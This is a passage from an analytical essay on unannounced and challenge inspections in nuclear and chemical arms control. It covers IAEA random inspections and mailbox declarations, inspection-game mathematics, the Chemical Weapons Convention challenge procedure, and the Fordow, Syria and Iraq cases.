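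The two hours are too short to undo the violation. An operator can cover a machine in that time but can hardly drain a cascade and reconnect its pipes. According to Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, the number of visits was to depend on how long a particular plant would need to modify its cascades and produce a significant amount of highly enriched uranium. If that took 30 days, four visits on random days of the year would have about a 29% chance of falling within those days, and twelve visits about 64%. Both figures fall short of the "high confidence" the IAEA aims for, so the visits alone did not guarantee detection. In the 1990s, inspectors also began to take swipe samples inside and outside the halls, so a visit may find traces of a violation that an earlier visit missed.

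The terms also suggest why states accepted surprise visits to some of their most secret industrial sites. Inspectors were not stationed permanently in the halls, the agreement gave an expected range for the number of visits, and two hours were enough to put away drawings or cover sensitive parts. The participants also owned competing plants, and common rules meant that none of them had to admit inspectors on worse terms than a rival. Since all of them wanted to sell enrichment without helping other countries build a bomb, they had reason to set a standard that future owners of the technology would have to meet.

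### Declaring before knowing who will check

A surprise visit to a cascade hall can expose misuse of the centrifuges, but not the diversion of material that passes through a plant between visits. A fuel plant receives cylinders of uranium gas and ships finished fuel assemblies nearly every day. To check every shipment, inspectors would have to be stationed there permanently, as the Americans were at Votkinsk. If they come once a month on a fixed date, the operator can make sure that everything in storage that day matches its declaration.

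Two researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Gordon and Sanborn, proposed a solution in 1984 for a planned American centrifuge plant. It rests on commitment before selection, the principle that New START later used for warhead counts, and works in four steps:

1. The operator measures each new item and files the result in a "mailbox", usually a secure computer that does not allow later changes.
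2. It keeps the item on site for an agreed retention period after filing.
3. The IAEA chooses its inspection dates at random and gives little or no notice.
4. The inspectors open the mailbox, choose items from the list and compare their own measurements with the declared values.

An operator who has filed a false value for an item cannot correct it or ship the item away if inspectors arrive the next day. The operator could instead leave the item out of the mailbox, but inspectors who found an item with no entry would know something was wrong without measuring it. Inspectors can also draw conclusions about items they never saw, because each of those items had the same chance of being on site during a visit.

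The IAEA now uses short-notice random inspections widely at fuel fabrication plants, typically with less than 24 or 48 hours' notice. Its 2014 guide gives the normal retention period as one to three working days. Operators usually submit files every day, protected by encryption, time stamps and digital signatures.

Trials at three fuel plants exposed practical difficulties. Inspectors visited a General Electric plant in the United States at two hours' notice in 1989 and 1990, but the plant had no proper mailbox, and the IAEA could not verify all the material flowing through it. At a Westinghouse plant in 1993, the operator filed declarations every day by fax and in a tamper-indicating computer, and the IAEA made eight random inspections in six months. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1994) concluded that the key elements were feasible and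 practical at a large plant. However, Sanborn and Lu report that a small percentage of items moved on too soon after the declaration for inspectors to check them. A violator who knew about this gap would put its false items there, so the share of items that escape inspection matters less than whether the operator can choose which ones do.

In the Swedish trial at ABB Atom in 1995–96, inspectors could enter the process area within 30 minutes. The operator preferred the method to ordinary inspections. But the IAEA lacked the resources to take enough samples for an adequate chance of detecting false values, and the operator could in principle have substituted material from one customer's batch for another's.

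### Twenty false items

Suppose the IAEA makes 12 random visits a year, the operator keeps each item for three days, and inspectors measure everything they find. If no two visits fall within the same three days, items declared on 36 of the year's 365 days will be checked, so a falsely declared item has about a 10% chance (36/365) of being caught.

If the operator files 20 false items on well-separated days, the chance that inspectors miss all of them is about 0.901²⁰, or 13%, so the chance of detecting at least one is about 87%. If the operator files all 20 on the same day, the items arrive and leave together, and inspectors see either all of them or none. The chance of detection is then about 10%, the same as for a single item, so a violator who understands the scheme will file them all on the same day.

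Production limits make detection more likely. If a plant finishes only five assemblies a day, 20 false ones take four days to make. At least some of them are then on site for six days in a row, which raises the chance of detection to about 20%. The IAEA can raise it further by lengthening the retention period. With a ten-day period, the chance is about 33% even if all 20 items are filed on one day. Measuring more items per visit does not reduce the roughly 90% chance that no inspector is there at the right time.

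But checking only a sample greatly lowers the chance of detection in the more favourable case, where the false items appear on separate days. If inspectors check one in ten of the items they find, each false item has only about a 1% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 falls from 87% to about 18%. Twenty false items together are much easier to find once inspectors are there, because a sample of ten from a store of 100 items has about a 90% chance of including at least one.

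At enrichment plants, Boyer and colleagues aimed for a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year. A single full cylinder of 5% product holds about that much, so the violator may need to falsify only one item. The retention period then has to be much longer:

| Random visits a year | Retention period |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days |
| 10 | 20 days |
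| 14 | 14 days |
| 18 | 11 days |

In each row, the number of visits multiplied by the holding period in days is about 200, so the IAEA can save on travel only if the operator stores cylinders for longer. Boyer and colleagues thought that 10 to 14 visits would be acceptable to both the agency and the operator. The nominal holding period at the time was 30 days, so an operator who accepted 14 random visits could have shipped its product in about half the time.

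They also wanted to catch an operator who fed undeclared uranium into the plant. This material would never appear in the mailbox, so holding declared cylinders longer would not help. Inspectors would have to find the extra cylinders while they were attached to the machines. In their example, a plant hides a fifth of its capacity and needs 19 days to produce 75 kg of uranium-235. The operator stops during the annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days. Thirteen random visits have just over a 50% chance (1 − (1 − 19/351)¹³) of hitting at least one of the 19 days. An operator that used only a tenth of its capacity would be easier to catch, because it would need about twice as long and seven visits would be enough for the same chance.

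The operator might still disconnect the cylinders after the IAEA announces an inspection but before the inspectors enter. Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras at the connection points, which the IAEA could switch on as it announced the visit. The IAEA would then have its own record of what happened before the inspectors entered.

### The best time for one surprise visit

Game theorists have studied since the 1960s how much a random inspection date is worth compared with a known one. In a simple version of the problem, inspectors always check a plant at the end of the year and can make one more visit during the year. A violator chooses when to begin cheating and wants to stay undetected for as long as possible, while the inspectors want to detect the violation early.

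If the violator knows that the visit will come at the midpoint of the year, it can begin on 1 January and be caught at the visit, or begin just after the visit and be caught at the end of the year. Either way it has six months. Any other known date is worse for the inspectors, because it leaves a longer gap before or after the visit.

Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, worked out how to choose the inspection date at random. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) cover the result in their survey, *Inspection Games*. Let the year run from 0 to 1, with a violation beginning at time s and an inspection at time t. If t is later than s, the violation lasts t − s. If the inspection comes before the violation begins, the violation continues to the end of the year and lasts 1 − s.

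The inspectors want a plan under which the violator expects the same time undetected whenever it begins, so that no starting date is especially good. Let f(s) be the density of visits at time s, which means how likely the inspectors are to come around then. If the violator waits a little longer before it begins, two things happen. Its expected time undetected shrinks at a rate of 1, since it loses that much time whether or not the visit has already passed. Its expected time also grows at a rate of f(s) × (1 − s), because the visit may come while it waits and leave it free for the rest of the year. These effects cancel out if

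f(s) = 1/(1 − s)

so the inspectors should be somewhat more likely to come as time goes on. They stop when the probabilities add up to 1. The total up to time b is −ln(1 − b), which equals 1 when b = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The visit therefore always comes within the first 63% of the year. A violator that begins right at that point has until the end of the year, which is 1/e, or about 37% of it. By construction, it can expect the same from any earlier start, and a later one leaves it less. Over a year, random timing cuts the expected time undetected from 6 months to about 4.4.

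The violator has to randomise too, because if it always began on 1 January, the inspectors could come on 2 January. Its best plan is to begin at the start of the year with probability 1/e, and otherwise at a random later time within the same 63% of the year.

But the 1/e result assumes that the violator doesn't react to the visit. An operator usually notices inspectors in its own plant, and it may be able to wait until they leave before starting a violation. Under the random plan above, a violator who did this would go undetected for about 63% of the year on average, compared with half the year under the known midpoint visit. No other plan does better than the midpoint against such a violator. If the average date of the visit is m, as a fraction of the year, starting at once gives the violator m on average and waiting for the visit gives 1 − m, and one of these is always at least a half.

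Researchers on nuclear safeguards had the same disagreement in the early 1990s. As Sanborn and Lu recount, Canty and Avenhaus showed in 1991 that random visits to a reactor's spent fuel store would detect a diversion sooner on average than periodic ones. They assumed that the violator had to choose the date of the diversion before the year began. Sanborn dropped this assumption in 1992 and found that, for a wide class of inspection plans, random visits detected diversions no sooner on average than simple periodic ones.

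Random timing still helps when the goal is to raise the chance of detecting a violation before a deadline. The best plan for this, as Sanborn and Lu describe it, is to divide the year into periods as long as the deadline, which is three months for spent fuel, and inspect at the end of each with a fixed probability. Suppose the IAEA can make two visits a year on average. If it always visits at the end of March and September, a violator can use the other two quarters without being detected in time. If it tosses a coin at the end of every quarter, a violator faces a 50% chance of timely detection whenever it begins, and watching past visits does not help. If the IAEA instead made exactly two visits every year, an operator that had already had both would know that no more were coming that year.

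The mailbox is another way to deal with an operator who waits until inspectors are gone to cheat. An operator who makes a false entry has committed to it before the inspectors visit, so during the retention period they cannot wait for them to leave before risking detection.

### An unannounced visit to Fordow

On 21 January 2023, IAEA inspectors made an unannounced inspection of Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. Two cascades there had been producing uranium enriched to up to 60% since the previous November. The inspectors found that the connections between them differed substantially from what Iran had declared. Iran's safeguards agreement required it to tell the IAEA of the change in advance, but it had not done so. The IAEA's director general reported this to member states in early February.

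The next day, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the plant draws off its product. The samples contained uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, far above the declared 60% and close to weapons grade.

Iran's atomic energy organisation blamed an inspector's mistake for the report about the cascades and said it had already explained the matter to the IAEA. Britain, France, Germany and the United States rejected the claim of an error as inadequate. As for the particles, Iran told the IAEA that "unintended fluctuations" in the enrichment level might have occurred when the plant began producing 60% uranium, or when operators replaced a cylinder of feed gas. The IAEA found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium at the higher level. By the end of May 2023 it had no further questions about the particles, and Iran had accepted more frequent inspections at Fordow.

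The visit is the best-known success of an unannounced inspection, but it is less clear how much the surprise helped. If the change was an honest mistake, inspectors would probably have found it on a scheduled visit as well. The lack of notice was decisive only if Iran would otherwise have restored the declared connections before inspectors arrived. Surprise mattered even less for finding the particles, which might have been there for two months. Both kinds of evidence were difficult to remove quickly, so an unannounced visit could find them in a single plant within two days.

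Iran could also influence who made such visits. In September 2023 it withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, which the safeguards agreement allows. Unannounced inspections also require access to the sites. The IAEA (2025) reported that after the military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency received no accounting reports on any safeguarded plant in the country. By 3 September it had been able to inspect only the Bushehr power station, on two days in late August.

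### What surprise costs and how it leaks

Unannounced inspections require some preparation from operators, but in some places they have saved a good deal of work. The IAEA guide describes reactors where inspectors had to be present whenever the operator moved spent fuel into dry storage. If a machine broke down, the inspectors went home or waited, sometimes for weeks, and the operator could not continue without them. The IAEA replaced this arrangement with cameras, mailbox reports and unannounced inspections, and both sides saved money. The operator no longer had to wait for an inspector, so it had its own reason to support the change.

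Setting up such a system takes time, though. Guards have to know what to do when inspectors arrive at a nuclear plant and ask for immediate entry. Some states require a government official to attend every inspection, and several have changed their laws so that a plant employee can stand in until the official arrives. Operators and inspectors then practise the procedure in trial visits. Operators learn from these preparations that surprise visits are possible and what they will involve, but not when they will happen.

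Much of the work of an IAEA visit is the same whether inspectors check five items or fifty, because they must travel to the plant and calibrate their instruments. Sanborn and Lu therefore expect fewer but more thorough random visits to take less effort than a full schedule of brief ones. Random plans also create work in the office. At a 1991 meeting, IAEA consultants worried about keeping plans confidential, about inspectors' morale, and about what to report on a plant that had not been randomly selected.

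Inspectors also have to enter the country without revealing their plans. Under INFCIRC/153, the state approves each inspector and issues a visa where it requires one. If it issued single-entry visas, every application would alert it to a visit. The Additional Protocol therefore calls for multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Even then, the host's officials might learn of a visit days ahead through a flight booking from Vienna, a hotel reservation or the customs papers for a detector.

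Such foreknowledge can defeat a mailbox. Suppose an operator must keep its items for three days and learns of every visit three days in advance. It files no false values during those three days, and by the time the inspectors arrive, every earlier item has gone. The chance of detection for each item drops from about 10% to zero, even though nobody has broken into the mailbox. If the retention period is ten days, the items from the seven days before the leak are still there, and each faces a chance of about 23% instead of 33%. The retention period therefore has to be longer than the warning a leak could give, which is a better guide to its length than the official notice period.

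The IAEA can also make its travel reveal less about upcoming inspections. According to *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, most teams in the Westinghouse trial came straight from Canada, where the agency has a regional office, and arrived at the plant unannounced. Inspectors who are already in a country for a scheduled visit can go on to a different plant. If a country has only one plant worth inspecting, the IAEA might have to send teams on some trips that end without an inspection, so that the operator can't infer from a booking that a visit will follow.

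## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Random visits and mailboxes work only at plants that a state has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has challenge inspections, which can reach undeclared sites. Any member state can request one, and the challenged state has no right to refuse. The inspectors come from the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

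The challenged state learns the site before the inspectors land, unlike a host under INF or New START. It can then negotiate the site's boundary and what inspectors may see, and up to five days can pass between the notice and the start of the inspection. Some draft AI treaties copy this procedure, although it has hardly been tried outside exercises.

### From the request to the airport

Article IX of the convention creates the right to request a challenge inspection, and Part X of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the steps. The requesting state writes to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. It must name the state to be inspected and the airport where the team will land, describe the size and type of the site, explain the suspected breach and the information behind it, and name an observer to travel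 with the team. It can withhold the site's location at first, but the director-general must give it to the challenged state at least 12 hours before the team is due to land.

The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members to vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. That takes 31 of 41 votes, and the two states in dispute cannot take part. An absent or abstaining member therefore helps the inspection go ahead. If the council instead had to approve each request by the same majority, 11 members could block it by not voting.

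A challenged state would probably have more warning than the 12-hour notice suggests. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) describes an exercise in which 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection of a chemical complex. They thought it unrealistic to expect a request to stay secret from the challenged state, since a council member or the inspectors' preparations could reveal it. They advised the requesting state to withhold the location for as long as possible, but a state with only one secret plant could guess the location once it learned of the request.

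Travel can add more time. In the workshop's scenario the OPCW wanted to send 30 inspectors, but two airlines each had ten seats a day, so the whole team needed two days to arrive. The experts proposed sending a small advance party that could start talks at the airport and then watch the gates.

### The longest permitted timeline

The table lists the maximum times that the US Commerce Department's office for hosting these inspections worked out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Times are in hours after the inspection team lands, except in the last row.

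| Step | Declared site, requested boundary accepted | Declared site, alternative boundary agreed at the airport | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice naming the site | 12 before | 12 before | 12 before |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Team reaches the site | 24 | 36 | 24 to 36 |
| Final boundary settled | 24 | 36 | 24 to 108 |
| Inspection begins | 27 | 39 | 108 |
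| Inspection ends | 111 | 123 | 192 |
| From notice to start of inspection | 39 | 51 | 120 |

Suppose a host that has declared nothing receives the minimum notice at 08:00 on a Monday and takes as long as the rules allow at each stage. The team lands at 20:00 that evening and reaches the site at 08:00 on Wednesday. Talks over the boundary can last another 72 hours, so the inspectors enter at 08:00 on Saturday. They then have 84 consecutive hours, until 20:00 on the following Tuesday, unless the host agrees to an extension.

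### The dispute over the boundary

The requesting state draws a "requested perimeter" around the site. It must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host objects, it has 24 hours after the inspection team lands to propose an alternative. The alternative must contain the whole requested area and should stay close to it, so the host can only enlarge the perimeter.

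A host may have a legitimate reason to want a larger area. Until the inspection proper begins, the team works in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary, so moving the boundary outwards keeps inspectors away from a secret building. But as Tucker notes, a larger area also gives a violator more places to hide things. Workers could carry a drum from the suspected building to a shed inside the new boundary without passing an inspector at a gate.

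If the two sides cannot agree on a perimeter within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the host's proposed perimeter becomes final, so the inspectors gain little by holding out. They still have a right of access inside the original perimeter, so the host can use the dispute to gain time but not to place the suspected building off limits.

### What exit monitoring catches

Part X lets traffic continue, without a movement freeze like New START's. The host only has to record the vehicles that leave, starting no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land. With the minimum notice, recording can start as late as 24 hours after the host learns which site will be inspected. The host then keeps its own log for up to another 24 hours, until the inspectors reach the gates.

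A truck that leaves on the first day may therefore go unrecorded, and one that leaves on the second may appear only in the violator's own log. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". A cooperative host can let some inspectors watch the exits sooner, but a violator is unlikely to do so.

Once the inspectors are in place, they can log and photograph traffic at every exit and examine departing vehicles, though the host can limit what they see inside. They have no right to search people, personal cars or anything that enters. During one practice inspection at a commercial plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums.

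From the third day, monitoring should catch bulk chemicals and large equipment, but papers or a computer drive can leave in an employee's car at any time. The requesting state can reduce the gap before the third day because it chooses when to file the request and can have satellites watching the site beforehand. A line of trucks leaving on the first morning would itself be evidence.

### Briefing, managed access and 84 hours of inspection

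Before the inspectors go in, the host gives them a briefing of up to three hours and a map of the site. It can point out areas, equipment and documents that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan and show it to the host. At an undeclared site, the two sides negotiate access to each building.

Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has withheld has nothing to do with the alleged breach. It could, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the door.

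The host can also let inspectors choose a fixed number of buildings or rooms at random. In the workshop's scenario, the host offered access to five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If one room hides a violation, inspectors who choose five at random have a one-in-three chance of picking it. Several experts in Tucker wanted the team to walk past all 15 open doors before choosing. They thought random choice worked best for places that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as rows of storage bunkers.

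The 84 hours are also short for laboratory work. The Technical Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse about five to seven samples on site. The team had to take the samples at least 48 hours before the end to have results before departure, which leaves the first 36 hours for deciding where to sample. The OPCW also required software that hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, the chemist learns only whether a chemical on the list of most dangerous chemicals is present, not which one. The team's equipment would not detect a new agent that is on none of the lists.

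### From "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

The United States had originally asked for much more. In April 1984 it presented a draft treaty in Geneva that provided for short-notice inspections with no right of refusal and became known for the phrase "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union resisted for several years, then accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987. Western governments now had to take seriously the possibility that foreign inspectors would enter their own secret sites.

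The United States later pressed for limits on inspectors' access. Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, writes in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that it was among the most vocal supporters of what became paragraph 41 of Part X. This paragraph requires the host to allow the greatest degree of access, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights and searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. Because of paragraph 41, a government does not break the convention when a court will not give it a warrant in time.

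The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* sets out the American rules in force in April 2026. The owner of a site has four hours to consent to an inspection, after which the government seeks a criminal warrant. Tucker writes that a site with three unwilling owners would need three warrants. Japan fines owners who refuse, which according to Asada leaves a greater possibility that an inspection will not take place.

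Chemical companies also had secrets to protect. Their most sensitive places are usually research laboratories and pilot plants, where a visitor might see a process that no competitor has. Governments of developing countries also wanted to limit the burden on their industry. In 1989 Britain proposed a milder "ad hoc" inspection, which a state could request without accusing anyone of a breach. Developing countries rejected it because it was too much like a challenge inspection and they did not want more inspectors at their industrial sites.

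Trial inspections suggested that sites could give inspectors access and still protect their secrets. Britain held trials at government sites mainly to learn how to protect military and intelligence secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop in Tucker that owners who prepared carefully had been able to offer some access to every building, however sensitive. He also advised hosts not to be too helpful, because that made inspectors suspect they were being led.

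Other trials exposed weaknesses. In Brazil, the inspectors spoke Spanish but no Portuguese and understood about three-quarters of what they heard. At American military sites, hosts tended to make their briefings as uninformative as possible. In one British exercise, the host shut the observer in a small room for being too curious, and the observer called a press conference to accuse the host of hiding information. All the trials used teams of about ten people, but a large complex might need three times as many.

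These results came from hosts with no violation to hide, most of whom wanted the exercise to succeed. They show that an honest state can protect its secrets and still satisfy inspectors. They are weaker evidence about whether inspectors could tell such a state from a violator that used the same covers.

### Is 120 hours too long?

How much the delay helps a violator depends on what it has to remove. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst whom Asada quotes in Thakur and Haru, conceded that the delay may seem long but argued that evidence of chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up. Modern instruments could find traces of an agent in the vessel where it was made, even after extensive cleaning. Other experts agreed. Inspectors can also begin sampling air, soil and waste water outside the boundary as soon as they arrive, so dragging out the talks does not stop their work.

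Some agents leave traces for much longer than 120 hours. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a forensic team found remains of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after an air attack. Cleaning up a plant that has made such agents in large amounts would probably take longer than 120 hours.

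The traces help only if inspectors reach the right vessel, and the host negotiates over access to it. Five days also gives the host enough time to drive away filled shells, sealed cylinders or a few barrels of raw material, which need not leave traces. It can remove documents in an hour. A small laboratory is easier to clean or strip than a factory, which matters more if the concern is a terrorist attack with a few kilograms of agent than if it is a military stockpile. American senators once discussed one tonne of agent as the threshold for a militarily significant violation. Asada doubts that such a figure is still useful, since much smaller amounts can now pose a serious threat.

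I therefore think the timeline is acceptable for finding out whether a factory has produced nerve agent, but much too long for finding stored weapons or written plans. Shortening it to 39 hours, the maximum for a declared site in the simplest case, would still leave time to empty a storeroom. Immediately freezing the site, with inspectors or cameras at the gate, would help more. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had the right to arrive without notice, but Iraq had accepted that under a Security Council resolution after losing a war.

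The US Defense Department regards the 108 hours after landing as an absolute right of the host, although others dispute this. If that view prevails, a state that uses all 108 hours has done nothing unusual, and observers can infer little from the delay. They can infer more from a refusal. The experts in Tucker expected that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of chemical munitions, because refusing would do it less harm than discovery.

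An innocent state may also refuse a challenge inspection, out of anger or to protect something else. Suppose that violators would refuse 80% of the time and innocent states 20% of the time. An observer who thought a violation 50% likely before a refusal should think it 80% likely afterward. If innocent states refuse half the time, the figure is only about 62%. The inspectors' report must assess how far the host cooperated, so the obstruction is at least recorded. The Executive Council then has to "address" any concerns, weak wording that reflects American opposition to letting it rule on whether a state had broken the convention.

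### Why nobody has requested one

In 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in the convention's early years. No state had requested one by the end of 2021, more than 24 years after the convention took effect (Bertha, 2021, *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The years from 2022 to 2026 are less well documented, but a request goes to all 41 members of the Executive Council, so a first request could hardly have stayed secret.

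Some governments have accused others of breaching the Convention but have not asked for a challenge inspection. By 2002 Cuba had accused the United States of breaches at its Guantánamo Bay base, and at a conference in 2003 the United States accused Iran of having stockpiled several kinds of chemical agent.

States have been reluctant to request challenge inspections partly because a request is a public accusation. India compared such inspections to entering another's house and said they should not become routine. Developing countries have treated them as a last resort after consultations fail, although under the convention such talks are "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. Britain argued that regular use would make requests less dramatic and deter violations better. Each year without a request makes the first one harder, because people will expect it to expose a clear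 violation.

Fear of a clean result may matter more to a government that believes its own accusation. Asada suggests in Thakur and Haru that Washington would rather leave a state under suspicion than have the public take an inconclusive inspection as proof of innocence. This worry is rational given the timeline, because a violator could move everything before the inspectors arrive. The requesting state would then have used its best intelligence only to make its opponent look compliant.

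A government requesting a challenge inspection must include the information behind its suspicion. If it has a source inside the plant, it may not want to reveal how much it knows. A government with thin evidence may fail to identify the right building, leaving inspectors only 84 hours to search a large complex.

For most states, fear of retaliation is the least convincing of the common explanations, but it matters for the United States. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If the target of an American request responded with its own request and the president refused it, the United States would break the convention. Greengarden expects the council to reject a baseless retaliatory request. But that would also take 31 votes, so 11 members could let the request through by supporting the target, abstaining or staying away.

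All of these explanations fit Iran in 2003. They fit Syria less well, because much of the evidence was public and several governments had already accepted the political consequences of accusing it.

### Syria and the substitutes for a challenge inspection

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. By June 2014 the last of the declared stock had left the country. Attacks continued, many of them with chlorine, and in 2018 the OPCW still could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete.

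The convention also provides for investigations of alleged use, but these normally begin when a state asks for help after an attack. The Syrian government was unlikely to request an investigation of itself, so the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether attacks had taken place. In 2015 the Security Council added a joint UN–OPCW body to identify those responsible. That body blamed Syria for several attacks, and Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate.

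In November 2016 the Executive Council also ordered inspections twice a year at the Barzah research centre near Damascus, with access to every building and room. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW told Syria that inspectors would come on 29 January. Two days before they were due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement, citing security. The inspectors first visited the site on 25 February, 37 days after the notice, which is more than seven times the warning a challenge inspection allows. They did not see all areas on that visit. By March 2018 they had completed two rounds of inspections and reported no listed chemicals in their samples and no forbidden activity.

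On 14 April 2018 the United States fired 76 missiles at Barzah, as part of joint strikes with Britain and France. Greengarden argues that governments with intelligence good enough to choose those targets should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Inspectors would have arrived on 12 hours' notice with an American observer and monitored the exits, and they could have inspected sites that Syria had never declared.

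The advantage would have been real but smaller than Greengarden suggests. He writes that monitoring the exits would have kept Syria from moving chemical weapons out undetected, but Syria would have had a day before it had to record what left, and it would then have kept the log itself. Chlorine, which he thought was the substance most likely to be at Barzah, also has ordinary uses and is not on the convention's lists. Syria could have limited the analysis to listed chemicals, so inspectors might have found nothing in the samples even if chlorine cylinders had been in the building the day before.

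It might also have refused entry altogether, which Greengarden considers likely. I think a request would still have been worth making for an undeclared site, where the OPCW had no other right to go. At Barzah, another inspection could well have produced a third clean result, and the governments that bombed the site had an obvious reason not to ask for one.

### The delay at Douma

The strikes followed an attack on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, which killed about 43 people. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission on 12 April, but the team could not enter the town until almost a week after it arrived in Syria. By then, government forces and their Russian allies had taken control of Douma.

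The OPCW said the risk to the team was too high. There were explosives in the area, and a hostile crowd confronted a reconnaissance party at two of the sites. Britain and the United States accused Russia and Syria of keeping the inspectors out, and the American envoy to the OPCW feared that Russians had tampered with the evidence. Russia denied both charges and blamed the delay on the Western airstrikes and UN security procedures.

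These accounts are more compatible than the accusations suggested. The danger could have been real even though the forces holding the town controlled how soon it became safe. It is unclear from the public record whether they delayed the team on purpose. The mission was not a challenge inspection, so Part X set no deadline for them to admit it.

Some chemical evidence survived the delay. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, but it reacts with wood, concrete and other materials, and some of the products last. In March 2019 the mission concluded that the attack had involved a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. Its mandate did not include naming who was responsible. The two-week delay mattered more for that question, which depended partly on whether the gas cylinders had fallen from a helicopter, because people can move a cylinder far more easily than they can remove chlorine compounds from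 a wall.

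## How Iraq blocked and delayed UN inspections, 1991–1998

UN inspectors in Iraq had the right to go to any site in the country without notice, which inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention do not have. If Iraq had respected that right, it would have had almost no warning. Instead, Iraqi officials held teams at gates, on roads and in a car park for between a few hours and 17 days. A team waiting outside a building shows the people inside what it wants to search, so the delays in effect let Iraq set its own notice period.

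### A right to go anywhere

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991 as part of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to declare within 15 days what it had and where. The Council assigned UNSCOM to check these declarations and supervise the destruction. The IAEA took on the nuclear programme, and UNSCOM could name additional sites for the IAEA to inspect. The Council would lift the embargo on Iraqi oil only if it judged that Iraq had complied, so Iraq had a strong reason either to disarm or to look as if it had.

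The resolution did not spell out the inspectors' powers, so UN officials drafted a list and sent it to Baghdad on 6 May. Tucker (1996) writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that Iraq first rejected the list as an infringement of its sovereignty and accepted it on 14 May only under heavy pressure from the Council. This exchange of letters became the basis of no-notice inspection. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), inspectors could move freely, enter any location, declared or undeclared, copy records, take photographs from the ground or the air, interview people and take samples out of the country.

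UNSCOM teams did not tell their Iraqi escorts the names of most sites until they arrived. According to Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, they took roundabout routes to keep the escorts from guessing the destination. On arrival they usually told the staff not to leave, while helicopter crews watched the perimeter for anyone removing equipment. The inspectors enforced this movement freeze themselves, unlike the one under New START, but they could do so only if they reached the site and could see its exits.

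Distant sites got more warning than the letters suggested. Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice before a UN helicopter flight so that its air defences could stand down. That is nearly as long as the INF Treaty's minimum notice of arrival. Inspectors tried to hide their target by declaring a large block of airspace, but anyone running a secret plant inside that block could still take precautions. In January 1999 UNSCOM suggested opening bases in Mosul and Basra. From these and Baghdad, its teams could have reached practically every listed site within two hours.

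### Trucks and documents in 1991

In June 1991 an IAEA team was looking for Iraq's uranium enrichment equipment. Iraq had trucked several of its calutrons, giant electromagnets that separate uranium isotopes by weight, from a nuclear research centre to army barracks at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. The inspectors glimpsed the load, but guards kept them out of the barracks for about three days. When they got in, the trucks had gone.

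The refusal at Abu Ghraib had given Iraq time to move the evidence, but US satellites helped UNSCOM's headquarters in New York follow the trucks to a military transport depot in Fallujah. Headquarters passed the location to the team over a secure link. The inspectors arrived on 28 June just as the trucks were leaving, chased them and photographed the calutrons while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

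The photographs proved that Iraq was concealing a nuclear programme, and the Council sent a stern warning. UNSCOM's final account of Iraqi obstruction, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), links the incident to a decision by senior Iraqi officials in late June to secretly destroy some of their hidden weapons. Iraq said it kept no records of the destruction, and UNSCOM spent the next seven years trying to establish what Iraq had destroyed.

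The next major confrontation began on 24 September 1991, when another IAEA team found documents and microfilm about the design of a nuclear weapon in a building in central Baghdad. Soldiers held the inspectors in the car park and told them they could leave only without the documents. After four days Iraq gave in, and the team took the documents away. The inspectors lost no evidence in this delay because they already had the documents when it began.

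In July 1998, UN inspectors searching Iraq's air force headquarters found a paper on the use of chemical munitions in the war with Iran, and Iraqi officials immediately took it from the chief inspector. The team had noted some of the figures, which implied that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraq still had the paper in January 1999, although the Security Council had demanded its return.

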